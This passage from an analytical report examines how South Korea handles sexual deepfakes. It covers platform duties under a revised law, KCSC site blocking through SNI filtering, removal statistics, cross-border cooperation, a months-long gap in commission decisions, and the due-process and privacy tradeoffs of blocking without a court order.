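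The law almost certainly covers sexual deepfakes, although its nickname suggests a different target and public debate has mostly been about false information and hate speech. Its duties apply to unlawful content in general, and sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is a crime. The government's 2024 plan had also already listed deleting obscene material among platforms' obligations under the Network Act. Platforms already had to delete sexual deepfakes under the Telecommunications Business Act, so for these images the revision mainly adds reporting procedures and public accounting. It does not cover private messages or closed groups, though it may cover open chat rooms.

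The US State Department said it had "significant concerns" that the law would harm American platforms and undermine free speech. It also said it expected Korea to keep its commitment not to discriminate against American companies. In December 2025, Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, had accepted that deepfakes were a real concern but wanted victims to have civil remedies, and warned against giving regulators a licence for "viewpoint-based censorship" (Park Ji-won, 2026, *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*).

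Shin Young-kyu, a director general at the KMCC, responded to the censorship charge by saying that platforms would first judge posts under their own guidelines and that courts would have the final word. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that faces penalties for leaving up unlawful posts, but none for removing lawful ones, has a reason to delete satire when in doubt.

The American objection is much weaker for sexual deepfakes. A regulator does not have to judge anyone's political views to decide whether someone has made a sexual image of a real woman without her consent. A civil suit is also a slow remedy for an image that can spread within hours, and the victim may not know whom to sue. Four of the eight designated platforms are Korean, and the same user threshold applies to all of them, which weakens the complaint about discrimination. But the law puts deepfakes and disputed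 political claims under the same system, so a trade dispute over political claims could make the KMCC more hesitant to enforce the rules on deepfakes.

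## Sites that do not answer: blocking access from Korea

Kim Byung-joon leads the KCSC team that tries to stop illegal images from spreading. At an Amnesty International forum in Seoul in August 2026, Kim said that overseas sites rarely comply with the commission's removal requests. "There is no practical way to compel them to do so," Kim added (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*).

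Many of these are pornography sites. Ahn Na-hyun, a team leader at Busan's support centre for victims, described them at a National Assembly forum in September 2025. They buy footage or accept it from contributors, and earn money from sales and advertising. Outsiders cannot be certain who owns them. Finding a contact address takes time and effort, and more sites ignore the centre than answer it. Some operators shut a site down under pressure but keep near-identical copies running under other names.

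Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of a site's pages on servers around the world and delivers them to visitors. An outsider may then see only the network's address, not the host's, so the KCSC has to go through the network before it can reach the host that holds the file.

Such sites have become a larger part of the problem. Adult sites accounted for 24% of the victims' images that the state's central support centre found in 2020 and 47% in 2023, while social media's share fell from 42% to 15%. Jeon Yun-jeong of the National Assembly Research Service presented these figures at the same forum. They cover all illegal sexual material, including secretly filmed footage.

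### How a block works

When the commissioners find material illegal and the site will not remove it, the KCSC sends its correction request to Korean internet providers. The providers add the site to a blocklist and refuse to connect their customers to it. Human Rights Now reports that since February 2019 the providers have used a newer technique that cuts the connection before the material enters the country.

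Older filters read the address of the page a customer requested, but most websites now use encryption, which hides that address. Because one server may host hundreds of sites, a browser usually has to send the site's name before encryption begins. That name, in a field called the Server Name Indication, is normally visible to the internet provider, whose equipment compares it with the list and drops the connection if it finds a match. The equipment can identify the site this way, but not the page the customer requested.

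The provider can therefore tell which encrypted site a user is visiting but not which page. To block one deepfake on X or YouTube, Korean providers would have to cut off X or YouTube for the whole country, which is hard to imagine over a single image, so the KCSC depends on the big platforms to delete such posts. Blocking suits sites where almost everything is illegal in Korea. Korea bans pornography sites altogether, so the KCSC does not have to show that every clip on such a site is a deepfake.

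This makes some of the KCSC's older statistics look doubtful. From 2016 to early 2020, it counted every sex-crime item as blocked if the foreign service had not deleted it. If many of those items were single posts on encrypted platforms, the blocks would have had little effect.

The Busan centre had even less success. In May 2025 it asked the KCSC to block about 60 web addresses, and a month later only two were inaccessible from Korea. Ahn said the KCSC reviewed the requests quickly, and blamed the poor result on its unclear legal power to make providers act. The filtering method may also be partly responsible, because providers cannot block a single page on an encrypted site. Ahn also complained that the KCSC asks for the victim's real name and identity document before acting, which causes further delay and creates another record that could leak.

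### What a block does for a victim

It would help to know how many deepfake cases end in deletion and how many only in a block. 백 and 박 give the KCSC's correction requests over deepfakes for each year, from 473 in 2020 to 23,107 in 2024, but do not separate the two outcomes. (From 2021 on, their figures are almost identical to the yearly numbers that the press describes as cases received, so those numbers probably count decisions.)

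The closest substitute comes from the central support centre, which sends its own removal requests. Jeon gave these figures for all the sexual material it handled:

| Year | Removal requests | Not deleted | Share not deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 156,136 | 58,972 | 38% |
| 2021 | 166,905 | 42,257 | 25% |
| 2022 | 206,908 | 50,453 | 24% |
| 2023 | 243,607 | 75,922 | 31% |
| 2024, January to June | 165,095 | 42,313 | 26% |

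Jeon attributed the failures to foreign servers and uncooperative companies. For these items, a block may be all that a victim can get.

A block has some value. The people whose opinion a victim fears most, such as classmates, colleagues and relatives, are mostly in Korea, and many of them would give up when they saw a warning page or an error. But anyone abroad or using circumvention software can still reach the original, and a viewer can save the file and post it somewhere else. The KCSC's hash database cannot prevent reposting on a site that does not use it.

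Ahn called blocking practically useless because people can get around it with a VPN. That seems too strong, since blocking is practically useless against people who trade in these images but much less so against a curious classmate.

Blocking may do more good when the target is a tool for making deepfakes. In August the commission blocked 64 overseas sites that used AI to turn pictures of real people into pornography, according to OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* (2026). Blocking these sites is meant to stop the people making the images, who in Korean school cases are usually in Korea. Police data in Jung's report show that people in their teens or 20s made up more than 90% of deepfake suspects, and a Seoul police team leader, Cho Seung-no, said many had treated it as entertainment among friends. Someone acting on a whim is more likely to give up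 at a blocked page than someone running a business. Still, 64 is a small number if new sites can open as easily as the old ones did.

### Reaching the host from abroad

The KCSC can also seek help in the host's own country through INHOPE, an international association of internet hotlines. When the KCSC finds an illegal image abroad, it can pass the address to a partner there, who can ask for the original to be deleted. Human Rights Now puts the network at 56 countries, mostly in Europe. INHOPE's hotlines deal mainly with child sexual abuse material. National laws largely agree on that material but much less on deepfakes of adults, so this route is probably more useful to victims who are minors than to adults.

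The Global Online Safety Regulators Network (GOSRN) is a forum where regulators compare methods and coordinate policy. It may help the KCSC learn how Britain or Australia handles a site that does not comply with removal requests, but it does not take down individual images.

The central support centre has an agreement with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that handles reports of child abuse material. Jeon reported 165 removals through international cooperation in 2023 and 4,390 in 2024. Even the 2024 figure is small compared with the roughly 165,000 removal requests the centre made in the first half of that year.

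Centre staff told Human Rights Now that their approaches to the United States had raised the removal rate on American servers from zero to 40%. Then more of the material came through servers in third countries, and removal became difficult again. The staff did not say whether operators had moved because of the removals. If they did, pressure on one country's hosts works only until operators find a host elsewhere.

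When the centre has to approach a site directly, it writes to both the operator and the hosting company. In the letter, it certifies that the footage is illegal and, to add pressure, mentions any police investigation and the Korean government's interest in the case. The centre used to send these letters only when police were investigating. It began sending them more widely after the United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, because foreign platforms were setting up contact points to comply. 백 and 박 explain that the act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. When the platform is American, a Korean victim may therefore get more help from American law than from Korean law, though either law is unlikely to deter an operator whom nobody can identify.

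Sometimes a personal contact is enough to get a video removed. In 2018 the centre got a Korean victim's video taken down from a Japanese site after PAPS, a Japanese support group, told it whom to write to.

Police have a related problem when they try to identify offenders. According to Jung, they sent 26,697 requests to foreign messaging services and platforms for user data, not removals, and received answers to about 15,466, or 58%. Response rates varied widely between companies, and Telegram's was well above the average.

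Cho wanted Korea to place liaison officers in the countries where the main platforms are based, and to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe invited Korea in 2023, but Korea had not joined by August 2026. The convention sets out how members preserve electronic evidence and help with each other's investigations. Joining could make it easier to find out who runs a site, but it would not oblige a foreign host to delete a picture.

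### The months without decisions

The KCSC cannot order a block without commissioners to vote on it. The president, the speaker of the National Assembly and a parliamentary committee nominate the nine members, so a political dispute can leave seats empty. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* describes a temporary shutdown of the KCSC amid political gridlock, when more than 12,000 illegal sexual images, including deepfakes, were pending removal for several months.

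The article dates this to mid-2024, which is probably a year too early. The KCSC made more than three times as many correction requests over deepfakes in 2024 as in 2023, which would be strange in a year with a long shutdown. The KCSC's total for all of 2025 was 15,808, but Monash Lens also writes that it reviewed more than 15,800 deepfakes between January and July 2024. Gong's report from that summer gave nearly 6,500 requests for the same months.

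If the article's figure covers January to July 2025, the commission had reached its total for the year by the end of July and decided almost nothing from August to December. MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025) reports that the KCSC received 9,443 removal requests over suspected deepfakes from January to March, up 167% on a year earlier. At that rate, the year would have brought nearly 38,000 requests. It seems much more likely that the commission stopped making decisions than that more than half of the expected requests never came.

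The gap most likely fell in mid-to-late 2025, although KCSC staff told Human Rights Now of almost daily deliberations in late September 2025. They may have been describing how the procedure is supposed to work, which is what their visitors had come to learn. Confirming when the gap fell would require a dated record of who sat on the commission.

The commission was deciding cases again in the first half of 2026, when it made thousands of correction requests over deepfakes. Some of these cases may have been left over from 2025, so the sharp rise in 2026 may partly reflect a backlog rather than new abuse. The electronic deliberation unit announced in August 2026 should save commissioners the time it takes to arrange a meeting. It would not have helped much in 2025 if the seats were empty, because commissioners still have to vote.

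### Blocking without a court order

The KCSC can ask providers to block a site without a judge's approval. The site's operator can sue afterwards, as Martyn Williams did over North Korea Tech, and may win. But someone who runs an anonymous abuse site is unlikely to sue in Seoul, and a reader who reaches a blocked page may not know what was on it. Mistakes can therefore last a long time. They can also be large, since a filter that works by site name blocks a site's lawful pages along with its illegal ones.

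Blocking also raises a privacy objection. To find the few connections it must drop, a provider has to check the site names that all its customers' browsers send, including those of people who have never looked for a deepfake. A list of the sites someone visits can reveal an illness, a political interest or a sexual orientation, even though the provider does not see the pages themselves. The same equipment will block any name the authorities add to the blocklist, and the KCSC's remit extends well beyond sex crimes.

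Supporters of fast blocking say that victims cannot wait for a court. Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at the August forum that victims' lives are already being devastated online while the justice system is still trying to identify offenders. Ahn argued that internet companies profit from appeals to free expression and ignore the people harmed by the images. That is a fair complaint about companies that host abuse, but it does not address the problem of readers losing access to lawful sites.

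The case for blocking a site before a judge reviews the decision is strong when the site exists to distribute sexual images without consent. A provider can lift a mistaken block the next day, but nobody can recall an image that hundreds of people have saved. The case is weaker for a site that mixes illegal images with lawful material. A judge could review each block within a few days, which would address much of the worry about mistakes without making victims wait. Review would not change the inspection of traffic, which is the same whoever orders the block.

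The government has since turned to site operators and their profits. Kim's *Even after deletion, it went back up* (2026) reported in May that the government was preparing a joint response to harmful sites. On 20 August, ministers announced a plan to make creating a site for illegally filmed material a crime in its own right, ban advertising for such sites and suspend bank transactions that bring in their profits, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Integrated Government Response Led by the Gender Equality Ministry* (2026). A criminal case would at least put the evidence before a judge, but prosecutors would first have to find the operator. A site that takes payment through foreign accounts may also lose little when a Korean bank stops serving it.
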